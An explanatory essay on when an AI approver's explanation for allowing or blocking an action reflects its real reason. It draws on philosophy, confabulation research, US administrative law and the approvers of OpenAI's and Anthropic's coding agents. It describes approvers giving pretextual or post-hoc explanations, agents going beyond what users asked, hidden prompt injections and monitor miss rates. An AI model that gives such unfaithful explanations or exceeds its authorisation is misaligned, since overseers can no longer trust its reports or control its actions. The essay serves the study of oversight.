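# What counts as a genuine reason when an AI approves or blocks an action

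## AI approvers and the different things called a reason

An AI approver is an AI system that decides whether a proposed action or request goes ahead. Some approvers check the actions of other software. For example, when a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs for a user) proposes a command, the approver allows or blocks it. In a benefits office, an approver decides, or helps an official decide, whether an applicant qualifies for a payment. On a social platform, it decides whether a post stays up. In a clinical trial, it compares a patient's records with the entry criteria and recommends for or against enrolment. Many of these systems attach a few sentences of explanation to the verdict. People naturally assume these sentences describe why the system reached that verdict, but they may not.

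### A blocked deletion

In the running example, a user tells a coding agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work in Git, a system programmers commonly use to keep a project's history. Local branches exist only on a programmer's own machine, while remote branches sit on a server that the whole team shares. The agent lists the remote branches, selects those whose names match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them, but an approver blocks it.

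The case comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about the approver it built for its coding agent. Anthropic adapted the case from a log of internal incidents and gives three grounds for a block: the request was vague, the deletion is destructive and irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches. Suppose the approver returns just those grounds as its explanation.

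At least three things in this story could be called a "reason". The *stated reason* is the one the decision-maker gives, here the explanation that the approver sent back. A *justifying reason* is a consideration that supports the decision under the applicable rules, whether or not it influenced the decision. The irreversibility of the deletion is one, if the rules require the approver to stop irreversible actions that nobody clearly authorised. An *operative reason* is a factor that produced the decision, so that changing it could have changed the outcome. If the approver would have allowed the command had the user written "delete the old ones on the server too", then the vagueness of the request was an operative reason.

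Ideally, the same consideration justifies the verdict, produces it and appears in the explanation, but each kind of reason can occur alone. The team may have a written rule that only the project's maintainer deletes shared branches. If nobody gave the approver that rule, it justifies the block but neither produced it nor appears in the explanation. A reason is merely operative when the model reacts to the word "production" in a branch's name, although the branch is an abandoned experiment and the rules don't mention names. A reason is merely stated when the approver writes that the branches belong to another engineer, which is false and made no difference to the verdict.

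A block is harder to assess when a good reason supports it but a different one caused it. Suppose the word "production" triggered the block, and the approver then wrote that the deletion can't be undone. That explanation is true and justifies the block under the rules, so a reviewer who checks only whether it is a good explanation will accept it. If the approver came up with the explanation after settling on the decision and presented it as what led there, it is a *post-hoc rationalization*. If it also conceals the reason that caused the block, it is a *pretext* as well. The same approver may later block a harmless deletion because a branch name contains "production" and allow a ruinous one because no branch name does.

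### What it is to act for a reason

Philosophers made similar distinctions long before AI approvers existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* separates normative reasons, which favour or justify an action, from motivating reasons, which the person acting takes to favour it and acts on. A government might tax sugary drinks because the tax will reduce child obesity, or because a few ministers hold stock in a maker of low-sugar drinks and stand to profit. The reduction in obesity favours the tax in both cases, but in the second it is not the government's motivating reason, or is only part of it.

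Some philosophers add a further kind, explanatory reasons. Othello's jealousy helps explain why he kills Desdemona, but he weighs her supposed infidelity, not his jealousy, as a consideration in favour of killing her. The encyclopedia lists "the agent's operative reason" as another name for a motivating reason. Here, "operative" has a wider sense, closer to "explanatory". A word in a branch name can be operative even if nothing in the approver treated it as a point in favour of blocking.

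Objectivists and perspectivists also disagree about justifying reasons, in a way that matters for approvers. Suppose the user did mean the remote branches. Objectivists hold that justification depends on the facts alone, so the block was a mistake, though perhaps an excusable one. Perspectivists hold that it depends partly on what the decision-maker knew or reasonably believed, so the block could still have been justified. Rules can settle the matter for a given system. Under Anthropic's instructions, whatever the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user says otherwise, so justification depends on what the user wrote, not on what the user privately wanted.

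The idea that an operative reason has to be a cause owes most to Donald Davidson. According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced in 1963 that reasons could not be causes, and he was mainly responsible for overturning that view. His argument appears in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). A person can have a reason to do something, and do it, without that reason being why they did it. Suppose a driver coming up to a turn knows that he ought to signal and that raising an arm is how to signal, and he raises an arm. He had a reason to raise it, but he may have been waving to a friend. If he did act for that reason, we can say he raised his arm because of it, and Davidson proposed that this "because" is the ordinary causal one we use to explain why a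 window broke.

Davidson defended this as the best available account because no rival explained the link between reason and action. Opponents have since tried to supply one that does. Some say that the intention accompanying an action can identify the reason for it without having caused it. That may work for human action, but it helps little with an AI approver, because nobody has independent access to an accompanying intention, whereas an investigator can at least find out whether a given fact made a difference.

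Another objection was that causes require laws, and no law connects reasons with actions. Davidson replied that we can be certain a rock broke a window without knowing any law that predicts which blows break which windows. Likewise, an investigator would not need a general theory of the model to establish that the vague request caused it to block the deletion.

Davidson took the causes of action to be mental. His "primary reason" pairs a favourable attitude with a belief that the action fits it. Jonathan Dancy objects, as the encyclopedia explains, that what favours an action is normally a fact, such as the rain that favours taking an umbrella. He adds that if the reasons people act on were mental states, nobody could ever act on a good reason. The definition of an operative reason used here is compatible with either view. It refers to factors that made a difference, so it doesn't require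 anyone to decide whether a language model has beliefs.

### Why the order of the text matters

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer text. A verdict and its explanation are therefore successive parts of the same output, and each can depend only on the text before it.

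If the approver writes "block" and then explains, the explanation cannot have produced the verdict, because it did not exist when the model computed "block". Instead, the verdict influences the explanation, because the word "block" is now part of the text that the model continues. The explanation could still be accurate. The model had the user's request and the agent's command as input at both steps, so the explanation may name the feature that led to the verdict. Even then, it is a report on an earlier computation, and its accuracy needs to be checked.

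When the model instead writes out its reasoning first (its *chain of thought*) and the verdict last, the reasoning can influence the verdict, but it may not. The request and the command might have made "block" nearly certain before the reasoning began, or the verdict might depend on a passing phrase rather than on the sentence a reader would pick out as the reason. Anthropic's approver uses both arrangements. A quick first pass gives a one-token verdict with no reasoning, and a second pass reasons before deciding, but only about the commands that the first pass flagged.

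Reading the explanation closely won't reveal which of these things happened. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is coherent with human reasoning and faithful if it accurately represents the model's reasoning. They argue that training on vast amounts of human writing, and then on human feedback, makes models good at giving plausible explanations but doesn't ensure that those explanations are faithful.

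### People misreport their reasons too

Psychologists have controlled the cause of a choice themselves and found that people explained the choice wrongly. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by said which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position when asked why, and virtually everyone denied that it had influenced them when asked about it directly. A survey of 378 people judging four different nightgowns also showed a bias toward the right.

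In another of their studies, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later had to name things such as a detergent. Memorising the pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. The students hardly ever mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, or that they liked the box.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked to explain a response often rely on a general theory of what would plausibly cause it, rather than on introspection. The best evidence for this is a study that used a passage from a John Updike novel. Two descriptions in the passage made no detectable difference to its emotional impact, but readers said the descriptions had increased it. Students who had read a version without the descriptions predicted almost the same effects. Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose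 situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that their own guesses about which factors would matter were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

A position effect shows up only across a group, so researchers can't use it to identify which shoppers gave a false reason, but they can identify individual false reasons in choice-blindness experiments. In the first, in 2005, 120 people looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and chose the more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the face they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed no more than 26% of the switches. About 13% of the explanations for switched faces cited something that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. Psychologists call a sincere but untrue explanation like this confabulation.

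Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about telling more than we can know*, repeated the procedure with 80 people and compared 228 explanations of real choices with 163 explanations of switched ones. They counted types of words and statistically compared the meanings of the texts, and found very few differences. This is probably the most useful of these results for anyone who has to judge stated reasons, because it means fluency and detail are poor evidence that a reason is real.

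The effect also occurs with moral and political opinions. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, secretly reversed people's answers on a survey of moral opinions. 69% of participants missed at least one of two reversals, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had just said. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, similarly switched people's answers to political statements in Argentina. People were less confident in the switched answers even when they hadn't noticed the switch, so they seem to retain some trace of the real decision that they can't report.

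The evidence is mixed. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran five studies with a total of 1,144 people. Participants made 100 choices between rental homes or between films, which differed on nine listed attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The reported weights had an average correlation with the weights that best fitted the person's choices of 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who had seen all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy estimated the weights less accurately than the person did. That counts against the idea that even correct self-reports are only good guesses. People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes.

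These results are probably compatible. Morris and colleagues asked about factors that were listed on the screen, while Nisbett and Wilson introduced factors that nobody would think to mention. Nisbett and Wilson's own theory predicts accurate reports when the true cause is obvious and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues on philosophical grounds that the stocking study has misled people about introspection, because introspection is supposed to reveal the process of deciding, not the psychological causes behind it. That may be a good defense of introspection, but it doesn't help a reviewer, who wants to know the causes.

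### What the comparison excuses

People who explain a choice they never made aren't lying, and a false explanation from an AI approver is likewise weak evidence of deliberate concealment. Demanding perfect self-knowledge from a machine would also be odd, since human officials have never had it.

"Humans do it too" doesn't stretch much further. A shopper can't judge the stockings a second time as if for the first, whereas an engineer who has kept the input and the same version of the model can run the blocked deletion again with one fact changed, as often as needed. A machine's reasons are open to a kind of checking that a person's never were, and it seems fair to hold them to it. The scale differs as well, since a quirk in a widely used approver repeats itself in every office or company that runs it. And the human record looks worst on hidden influences like shelf position. Deciding on a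 benefit or a loan mostly means weighing listed facts, which is closer to choosing a home from nine attributes, where people reported their own weights rather well. (Those people were following their own preferences and not somebody else's rules, so the comparison is loose.)

### What reasons are for

How much this matters depends on what someone wants the reason for. One use is to improve the decision, because a decision-maker who has to write out the grounds first may find that there aren't any. This works only if the writing comes before the verdict and affects it. In Anthropic's tests, adding the second pass, which reasons, cut the share of harmless commands blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let through more of the dangerous ones. The second pass also drops the first's instruction to err on the side of blocking, so the reasoning may not explain all of the reduction.

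Reasons also let other people check a decision. A supervisor checking whether the rules allowed a block needs a justifying reason, even if it's one the approver never used. But to predict how the approver will handle the next hundred commands, the supervisor needs the operative reason, the one the approver acted on.

The person affected needs both, because they have to know what to dispute and whether disputing it could change anything. In the example, the approver tells the user that they may have meant only the local branches, and the user replies that they meant the shared ones too. If that doubt caused the block, the reply should help lift it. If the word "production" caused it, the approver will block the command again, and the user won't know what to argue next.

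## What courts accept as a public agency's reason

Administrative law, which governs how public agencies make decisions, has long dealt with officials who explain themselves badly, late or dishonestly. In the United States, a court reviewing an agency's discretionary decision judges it on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. If those grounds are inadequate, the court won't uphold the decision, even if the agency could have given better ones. This rule only partly fits an AI approver that blocks a command for one reason and defends the block with another, because judges developed it for a different problem.

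### An order that failed with its stated ground

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Federal Water Service Corporation, a holding company for water, gas and electric utilities, wanted to reorganize. Under a 1935 statute, it needed approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal agency that regulates the trade in shares. The managers controlled the company through one class of its stock, and the Commission objected to their first three plans, which gave that class a stake in the reorganized company. The fourth plan, in 1940, gave nearly all of the reorganized company to the owners of a different class, the preferred stock.

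While the plans were pending, the managers bought 12,407 of the 159,269 preferred shares through brokers. They admitted that they wanted to protect their interests in the company. Under the fourth plan, their preferred shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock.

The Commission found no fraud and accepted that the managers had bought their shares honestly, openly and at a fair price. But it refused to let those shares convert like everyone else's, and approved an amended plan that made the managers surrender them for what they had paid plus 4% interest. Managers are fiduciaries, people whom the law obliges to act for the benefit of others, and the Commission said it was only applying principles that courts had already established for fiduciaries.

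The Court looked to the Commission's own opinion for the basis of the order, then checked whether courts had in fact laid down the principle the Commission relied on. It found that they had not, so the order was wrong on its stated ground. The cited cases dealt with matters such as a scheme to defraud creditors and the duties of trustees holding property for others. The Commission also conceded that courts did not forbid officers to buy their company's stock merely because they were officers.

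The Commission's lawyers offered a better ground for the order. They argued that managers control the timing of a reorganization, which gives them such an advantage that a strict ban makes sense even if every purchase is fair, and that the Commission knew this from long experience. Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for the Court, agreed that the statute gave the Commission broad power to act on such considerations, but said the Commission hadn't done so. It had formed no judgment of its own about what investors or the public needed. To uphold the order on the lawyers' ground, the Court would have had to make that judgment itself, and Congress had assigned it to the Commission.

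In appeals from lower courts, by contrast, a higher court upholds a correct result even if the judge below gave a wrong reason, because it would be wasteful to send the case back just to have the judge reinstate it. Frankfurter compared the Commission to a jury rather than a lower court. When a result depends on a fact that only a jury may find, and no jury has found it, the appeal judges can't find it themselves. The rule is therefore mainly about who has the authority to decide. Frankfurter also gave a practical reason for it, that courts can't review a decision unless they know the considerations behind it.

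Suppose an approver blocks the deletion of the old branches, saying that company policy forbids it, but no such policy exists. The approver's vendor then points out that the deletion would have been irreversible. Under the *Chenery* rule, that reason comes too late and from the wrong party, even though it may be an excellent reason for a block, so the request should go back for a new decision.

Hugo Black, writing for the three dissenting justices, thought the Commission's grounds were clear enough. The managers had paid about $328,000 for stock that would have a book value of about $1.16 million under their own plan, and the Commission had found this unfair to investors. Black saw no point in making the Commission "use more words". Later events partly supported him, since the Commission reached the same result again and the Court upheld it in 1947, in an opinion by Justice Murphy, one of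 the earlier dissenters.

The Commission might have avoided the dispute by issuing a general rule against such trading. In a letter to the Chief Justice nine days before the decision, Frankfurter (1943) agreed that this would have created "a totally different situation". Although the case was about disclosing one's grounds, he preferred to convey the point "by innuendo" so that the Commission wouldn't take it as a hint to issue such a rule.

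### Connecting the facts to the choice

An agency's reason must be sound as well as timely. The Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies act, requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Lawyers usually explain this standard with *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1983. The federal traffic safety agency had a rule requiring carmakers to install either airbags or automatic seatbelts, and the carmakers planned to use belts that people could easily detach. In 1981 the agency scrapped the requirement because it expected so many people to detach the belts that it could no longer predict a real safety benefit.

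The Court said that an agency must show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". It then listed four ways to fail, which translate fairly easily to the blocked deletion:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. An approver would do this if it blocked a command because of a word in a branch's name.
- The agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem. An approver might never check whether the user had mentioned the server.
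- The agency's explanation runs counter to the evidence in front of it. An approver might write that the branches belong to another engineer when the log shows that the user created them.
- The explanation is so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

The traffic agency had ignored an important aspect of the problem. The weakness of detachable belts was a reason to stop accepting them, but it had no bearing on airbags, which the agency still considered effective. Yet the agency's statement never discussed requiring airbags alone. In court, the decision's defenders argued that airbags were difficult to fit in small cars and that the public might be hostile. The Court refused to consider these reasons because the agency had not given them.

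The agency had also dismissed automatic belts too quickly. It cited "substantial uncertainty" about their benefits, but surveys showed that drivers with automatic belts used them at more than twice the rate of drivers with manual ones. The Court accepted that an agency may act under uncertainty if it explains the available evidence and why it isn't looking for more.

The standard doesn't require an agency to discuss every conceivable alternative, and a court will uphold an unclear explanation if it can reasonably follow the agency's reasoning. Judges can check most items on the list by comparing the explanation with the evidence and the statute. Only the item about forbidden factors concerns what the agency relied on, and judges ordinarily rely on the explanation for that too. An AI approver could therefore meet the standard by citing irreversibility, even if it had reacted to the word "production".

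### The record and the official's mind

In 1969, the Secretary of Transportation gave final approval to a six-lane highway through Overton Park in Memphis. The road would destroy 26 of the park's 342 acres and separate its zoo from the rest of the park. Federal law allowed funding for such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative, and the Secretary did not say why he thought there was none. When residents and conservation groups sued, the government prepared affidavits (sworn written statements) for the lawsuit to show that he had made the decision himself and that it was sound. Two lower courts relied on them.

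In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe*, Justice Marshall (1971) wrote for the Supreme Court that the affidavits were only post hoc rationalizations and an inadequate basis for review. He sent the case back so that the trial court could examine the full record that the Secretary had when he made his decision. The Secretary's decision had a "presumption of regularity", meaning that courts assume officials have done their duty properly until someone shows otherwise. But Marshall said the presumption did not exempt the decision from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review".

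If the record alone did not show what the Secretary had considered, the trial court could ask for an explanation written after the decision. The court would have to view that explanation critically, because it would be partly a post hoc rationalization. It could even call the officials to testify.

Courts usually avoid that last step because of *United States v. Morgan* (1941), which arose from a long dispute over rates that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for market agencies. Earlier in the dispute, as the U.S. Supreme Court recounted in 1938, the Secretary answered written questions and testified about the hearing he had given the agencies. In *Morgan*, the Court held that the trial court should not have let the agencies question him about how he had reached his conclusions, how thoroughly he had studied the record or how he had consulted his subordinates. It also held that the strong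 views he had expressed on matters in the case did not disqualify him.

Marshall turned this reluctance into a rule. If officials made findings when they decided, a court needs "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before it may question the officials. If they made none, questioning them may be the only way to review the decision. Officials therefore have a good reason to write down their grounds at the time, and once they have, courts will rarely ask whether those were the real grounds.

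### The citizenship question

Courts sometimes ask whether an agency's stated reason was its real one, as the U.S. Supreme Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). In March 2018, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross announced that the 2020 census would include a citizenship question. The only reason he gave was that the Justice Department had requested better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters.

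Career staff at the Census Bureau had advised against the question. They estimated that it would cost an extra $27.5 million, reduce responses from noncitizen households by at least 5.1% and lead to at least 154,000 fewer people being counted correctly (Flesch, 2022, *Honesty in Reason*). The Court nevertheless held, by five votes to four, that Ross had met the ordinary standard because he had weighed the evidence and explained his choice reasonably.

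Chief Justice John Roberts, the only justice in both majorities, then joined the other four justices to send the decision back anyway, because the stated reason seemed "contrived". The evidence came largely from more than 12,000 pages of internal documents. The government agreed to add them to the record after a late memo from Ross showed that the record was incomplete.

According to these documents, Ross began working towards a citizenship question about a week after taking office, and nothing from that time mentions voting rights. His director of policy did not know why Ross wanted the question, but saw it as his task to "find the best rationale". The director first tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration review office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. Commerce staff then suggested the Justice Department's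 Civil Rights Division, which showed interest only after Ross personally contacted the Attorney General. Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that the Justice Department sent. The Justice Department then declined to meet the Census Bureau to discuss other ways of getting the data.

Roberts found nothing improper in any single step. Officials may take office with a policy in mind, ask lawyers to build the legal case for it, and have political reasons they don't state. He objected to the mismatch between this whole history and the only reason Ross had given. Agencies, Roberts wrote, must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions". The Court did not hold that the question itself was unlawful. It never established why Ross wanted the question, and it didn't need to know that to conclude that his stated reason had not produced the decision.

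Justice Clarence Thomas, in dissent, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the agency's sincerity. He thought the evidence showed, at most, that Ross had other reasons as well. Ross had changed his plan after hearing from the Census Bureau, which Thomas thought was hard to reconcile with pretext. Thomas argued that if two readings of the evidence were equally plausible, the presumption of regularity required the Court to choose the innocent one. He expected opponents of almost every significant decision to bring similar claims.

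The two sides disagreed more about the evidence than about the test. Thomas held that pretext could matter only if the stated reason "did not factor at all" in the decision. Roberts likewise accepted that unstated reasons don't invalidate a stated one. Both seem to allow a stated reason that contributed to the decision, even if a different reason was the main one.

### What courts leave unasked

Under these cases, courts ask whether the agency itself had adopted the reason by the time it acted, and whether the reason fits the evidence and the law. They seldom ask whether the reason was the psychological cause of the decision. *Chenery's Contemporaneous Rationale Principle and Chenery Cheating*, an article in an administrative law newsletter, contrasts this with how courts sometimes review legislatures, asking only whether lawmakers could have had a reasonable justification. For an agency's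 discretionary decision, courts ask whether the justification the agency gave at the time was lawful and reasonable, and they can answer either question without knowing what the decision-makers were thinking.

Lawyers use "post hoc" more narrowly than this report does. They count from the agency's official act, not from when someone settled on the result. Suppose an official makes up his mind on Monday, has his staff write a justification on Tuesday, and signs the decision and the justification on Wednesday. A court would treat the justification as on time, even if it is a post-hoc rationalization in this report's sense. The court would probably never find out and, judging by what Roberts was willing to tolerate, might not object much if it did.

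It is sensible for courts to focus on an agency's written justification. An agency consists of many people with different motives, and Ross's own director of policy didn't know what Ross's were. Questioning officials might not help, because a cabinet secretary under oath may know no more about what moved him than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers knew about their own choices. Outsiders can at least test the written justification and hold the agency to it in the next case.

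### Disputes about the rule

Black's complaint about wasted effort has persisted. *Chenery Unmasked*, a law review article, argues that the Court was wrong to adopt a categorical rule, because relying on a late reason is sometimes sensible. Judges have responded by "cheating", which has left the law needlessly confused. Judges created the rule, which the Constitution doesn't require, to use the courts' time well and encourage agencies to take responsibility. The article urges them to replace it with a flexible test of reasonableness.

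The case for accepting a late reason is strongest when nobody doubts that the agency would make the same decision again. But a court usually has to guess whether the agency would, and the agency's lawyers will always say yes. A flexible test would also weaken the rule's incentive for agencies to think before deciding, because they could expect their lawyers to supply reasons later. Much depends on how often courts would guess wrong, which neither side seems to have measured.

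Some judges have recently suggested a narrower exception, for pure questions of law. For forty years, under *Chevron*, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Washburn Law's *Modern Administrative Law 2026 Supplement* (2026) counts this change among the most significant in the field. Courts now determine the statute's single best meaning themselves. If a court finds that the agency's action matches that meaning, the agency may have nothing left to reconsider.

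The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Environmental Defense Fund v. EPA* (2026), a commentary by the advocacy group's regulatory counsel, collects the decisions. In the title case, opponents of a 2020 air pollution rule argued that a federal appeals court could not uphold it as the best reading of the statute, because the agency had relied on its discretion under *Chevron*. Judge Henderson wrote that it was "far from certain" that *Chenery* applied, but the court did not decide the question because it found that the agency had also defended the rule as the best reading. In *MoneyLion*, a trial judge held that *Chenery* doesn't limit which arguments about a statute's meaning a court may consider. Judge Randolph Moss was more cautious, noting that the Supreme Court had not addressed the issue and that only it could overrule its own decisions. But he said courts should consider whether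 a remand (sending the decision back) would leave the agency anything to do.

This exception fits Frankfurter's reasoning, because the 1943 rule protects judgments that only the agency may make. When a decision does depend on such a judgment, courts still seem to reject reasons the agency offers late. A commentary on Casemine, a legal research site, describes a case in which the Fifth Circuit refused to let the federal health department defend a decision on appeal with a new reason.

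In *Thin Rationality Review*, Gersen and Vermeule (2016) question how demanding courts are. They counted 64 challenges since the Supreme Court's 1982 term in which the Court decided whether an agency had acted arbitrarily, and agencies lost only five. They consider *State Farm* an outlier, though law professors love it and judges cite it by rote. Their preferred example is *Baltimore Gas*, from the same term, in which the Court let the nuclear regulator assume, for licensing purposes, that permanently stored waste would have no significant effect on the environment. The count covers only Supreme Court decisions, and Gersen and Vermeule acknowledge that agencies do somewhat less well in the federal appeals court in Washington.

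Gersen and Vermeule also think courts should demand less. Agencies lack time and information, so they may have good "second-order" reasons for choosing without having worked out which option is best. Experts may also have valid reasons that they can't fully explain to a generalist judge, and trying to explain them will distort them. On this "thin" view, an agency must still act on reasons, but those reasons may include the limits of what it can know or find out. However, an agency with no reason could also claim that it can't explain its decision to a judge. Gersen and Vermeule would keep the duty to explain but adjust it to allow for the difficulty of explaining, so judges would still have to distinguish agencies that can't fully explain their reasons from agencies that have none.

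Benjamin Eidelson's *Reasoned Explanation and Political Accountability in the Roberts Court* (2021) defends the rule on different grounds. He argues that the Court was trying to make an administration politically accountable for its choices, both in the census case and in a 2020 decision on the program protecting people brought to the country as children. (He was co-counsel for some of the challengers in the 2020 case.) Voters can't respond properly to a policy if its stated reason is a pretext, if the real justification appears only in a legal brief a year later, or if officials avoid responsibility by claiming that the law left them no choice.

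This partly answers the argument in *Chenery Unmasked*. Even if the agency would reach the same result again, the public has an interest in making it say openly, at the time, that it chose that result. This answer is much stronger for national policies than for routine rulings, which few voters will hear about. Eidelson himself grants that some objections to the approach have force, including doubts about whether it works.

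### Applying the rules to a model

An AI approver satisfies the timing rule almost automatically, because it can return a verdict and an explanation together, so the explanation is already on record when the decision takes effect. A lawyer would call that explanation contemporaneous even if the model wrote it after the verdict and it may therefore be a rationalization. The rule does stop the agency, or the company that supplied the model, from substituting a new reason later.

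*State Farm* may also be easier for a model to satisfy than for an agency. When writing takes effort, silence on a subject suggests that nobody thought about it, and the traffic agency's silence about airbags counted heavily against it. A language model can add a paragraph on airbags, or any other subject, with almost no effort and without changing its verdict. A thorough explanation from a model is therefore much weaker evidence that the points it covers played a part in the decision.

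The census test is easier to pass for a similar reason. Ross was vulnerable because he gave only one reason. Flesch's advice to agencies on avoiding a finding of pretext includes a section on giving more than one. A model that routinely lists several grounds will often include one that influenced its decision, along with others that didn't.

The presumption of regularity is harder to transfer to an AI model. In his dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's census case, Justice Thomas based it on respect for another branch of government, whose officers take an oath and have a constitutional duty to carry out the laws faithfully. A model has taken no oath and has no career to lose. It still seems fair for a court to presume that the officials who chose and configured the system acted in good faith, but that doesn't make the system's explanations accurate. Any presumption in favor of a model's stated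 reasons should rest on tests of how often those reasons actually determine its decisions.

The case against examining the decision-maker's motives is also weaker for an AI. Roberts described inquiries into officials' motives as "a substantial intrusion" into another branch. Rerunning a stored request with one fact changed doesn't intrude on anyone or take an official away from work. It is also more informative than asking the model afterwards why it blocked a command, which only produces more text that may not be accurate.

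The census case was close to an accidental experiment of this kind. Ross was pursuing the citizenship question before the Justice Department asked for it, so the plan existed before its stated reason did. An investigator can deliberately test an approver in the same way, by removing the fact cited in its explanation and checking whether the verdict changes.

Some lawyers already want to hold an agency's AI to a stricter standard than its officials. Elliot Ping, in *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, argues that such a system must do three things reasonably well if its decisions are to survive review:

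- It must use the available evidence accurately and be at least as unbiased as a human decision-maker.
- It must explain its decisions in enough detail that another model or a person could, at least in theory, reproduce them.
- Its explanations must be faithful to the process it actually followed.

Ping derives the demand for faithfulness from *Chenery*'s general rule that agencies can't rely on after-the-fact justifications. But *Chenery* doesn't go that far. Frankfurter required the Commission to stand by the grounds in its opinion, and never asked whether those grounds had actually motivated the commissioners. The census case supports Ping better, because the Court rejected a timely and otherwise adequate reason for not being genuine, though only on unusually strong evidence. Ping's conclusion still seems right, for a different reason. Courts can largely avoid asking whether an official's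 stated reasons were the real ones because they presume good faith and have no good way to check. They have no comparable basis for presuming good faith in a model, and they can check whether its stated reasons were the real ones.

Ping doubts that chain of thought can yet supply faithful explanations. Models can show confirmation bias while reasoning, or start on one line of argument and switch at the last moment. Writing out the steps also raises the model's confidence at each step, which makes some kinds of error harder to detect. And people tend to trust automated systems too much, especially when the explanation is plausible.

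Some decisions may have no reason that a model could faithfully put into words. The quick first pass in Anthropic's approver doesn't reason, for example, so citing irreversible harm to explain its verdict would be a guess. Gersen and Vermeule's second-order reasons suggest an honest alternative, which is to say that a fast filter, told to err on the side of blocking, flagged the command. The operator could defend that statement with the filter's measured error rates. It might satisfy a programmer who can ask for a second look, but a person refused a benefit by the same kind of filter would still not know which fact to dispute.

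## Deciding which decisions need a reason and recording it

A court that holds an agency to its original reasons can look for them in the agency's file. An AI approver's file contains only what its operator chose to store, which for many decisions may be little more than the word "allow". OpenAI and Anthropic both run approvers for coding agents, but they differ in which decisions get a written reason.

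### Codex: a rationale with each review

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can read files, edit the project and run commands but normally can't reach the internet. By default it asks the user before doing anything that crosses the boundary. In Auto-review mode it instead asks a second Codex agent, the reviewer. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a snapshot of OpenAI's own use. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, where nobody reviewed them, and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

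The reviewer rates how risky the action is and how clearly the user authorised it. Under the policy in OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, low-risk and medium-risk actions can go ahead unless a rule forbids them. A high-risk action also needs enough authorisation from the user, and a critical-risk action never runs. If the review crashes or produces unreadable output, the action doesn't run either. The reviewer returns a rationale with its verdict, according to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation. After a denial, the main agent receives that rationale and an instruction to find a materially safer path or ask the user.

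Trębacz and colleagues report that the reviewer approved 99.1% of real requests to leave the sandbox. They compared its decisions with requests that users had approved, so the figure mostly measures how rarely it blocks something a user would allow. On artificial test cases, the reviewer denied 90.3% of "overeager" actions, in which an agent goes further than the user wanted, and 99.3% of actions prompted by hostile instructions hidden in a file or web page.

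As of April 2026, a review produced a status, a risk level, a rating of the user's authorisation and a free-text rationale, according to *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026). Only the status was compulsory, so a valid record could contain a verdict and no reason. Transcripts of the reviews stay on the user's machine by default. A company that wants central logs has to switch them on, and even then they omit the text of users' prompts unless someone changes a second setting. OpenAI changes that setting for its own staff, according to *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026). Ordinary security logs show its investigators that a file changed, but not what the user had asked for.

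### Claude Code: reasoning only after a flag

Anthropic's approver is part of "auto mode" in its coding agent, Claude Code. Willison (2026) recorded the launch of auto mode on 24 March 2026 in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Auto mode is now the default mode on three of the company's subscription plans, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

Many actions never reach the approver. Claude Code runs tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, from a fixed list. It also edits files inside the project without a check, because the project's history makes those edits easy to review. Everything else goes to the one-token first stage, where "yes" means block and "no" means allow, and only a "yes" brings in the second stage, which reasons. Anthropic measured the error rates of both arrangements:

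| Error | Test cases | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a harmless action | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Missing an overeager action | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Missing an attempt to leak data | 1,000 artificial cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

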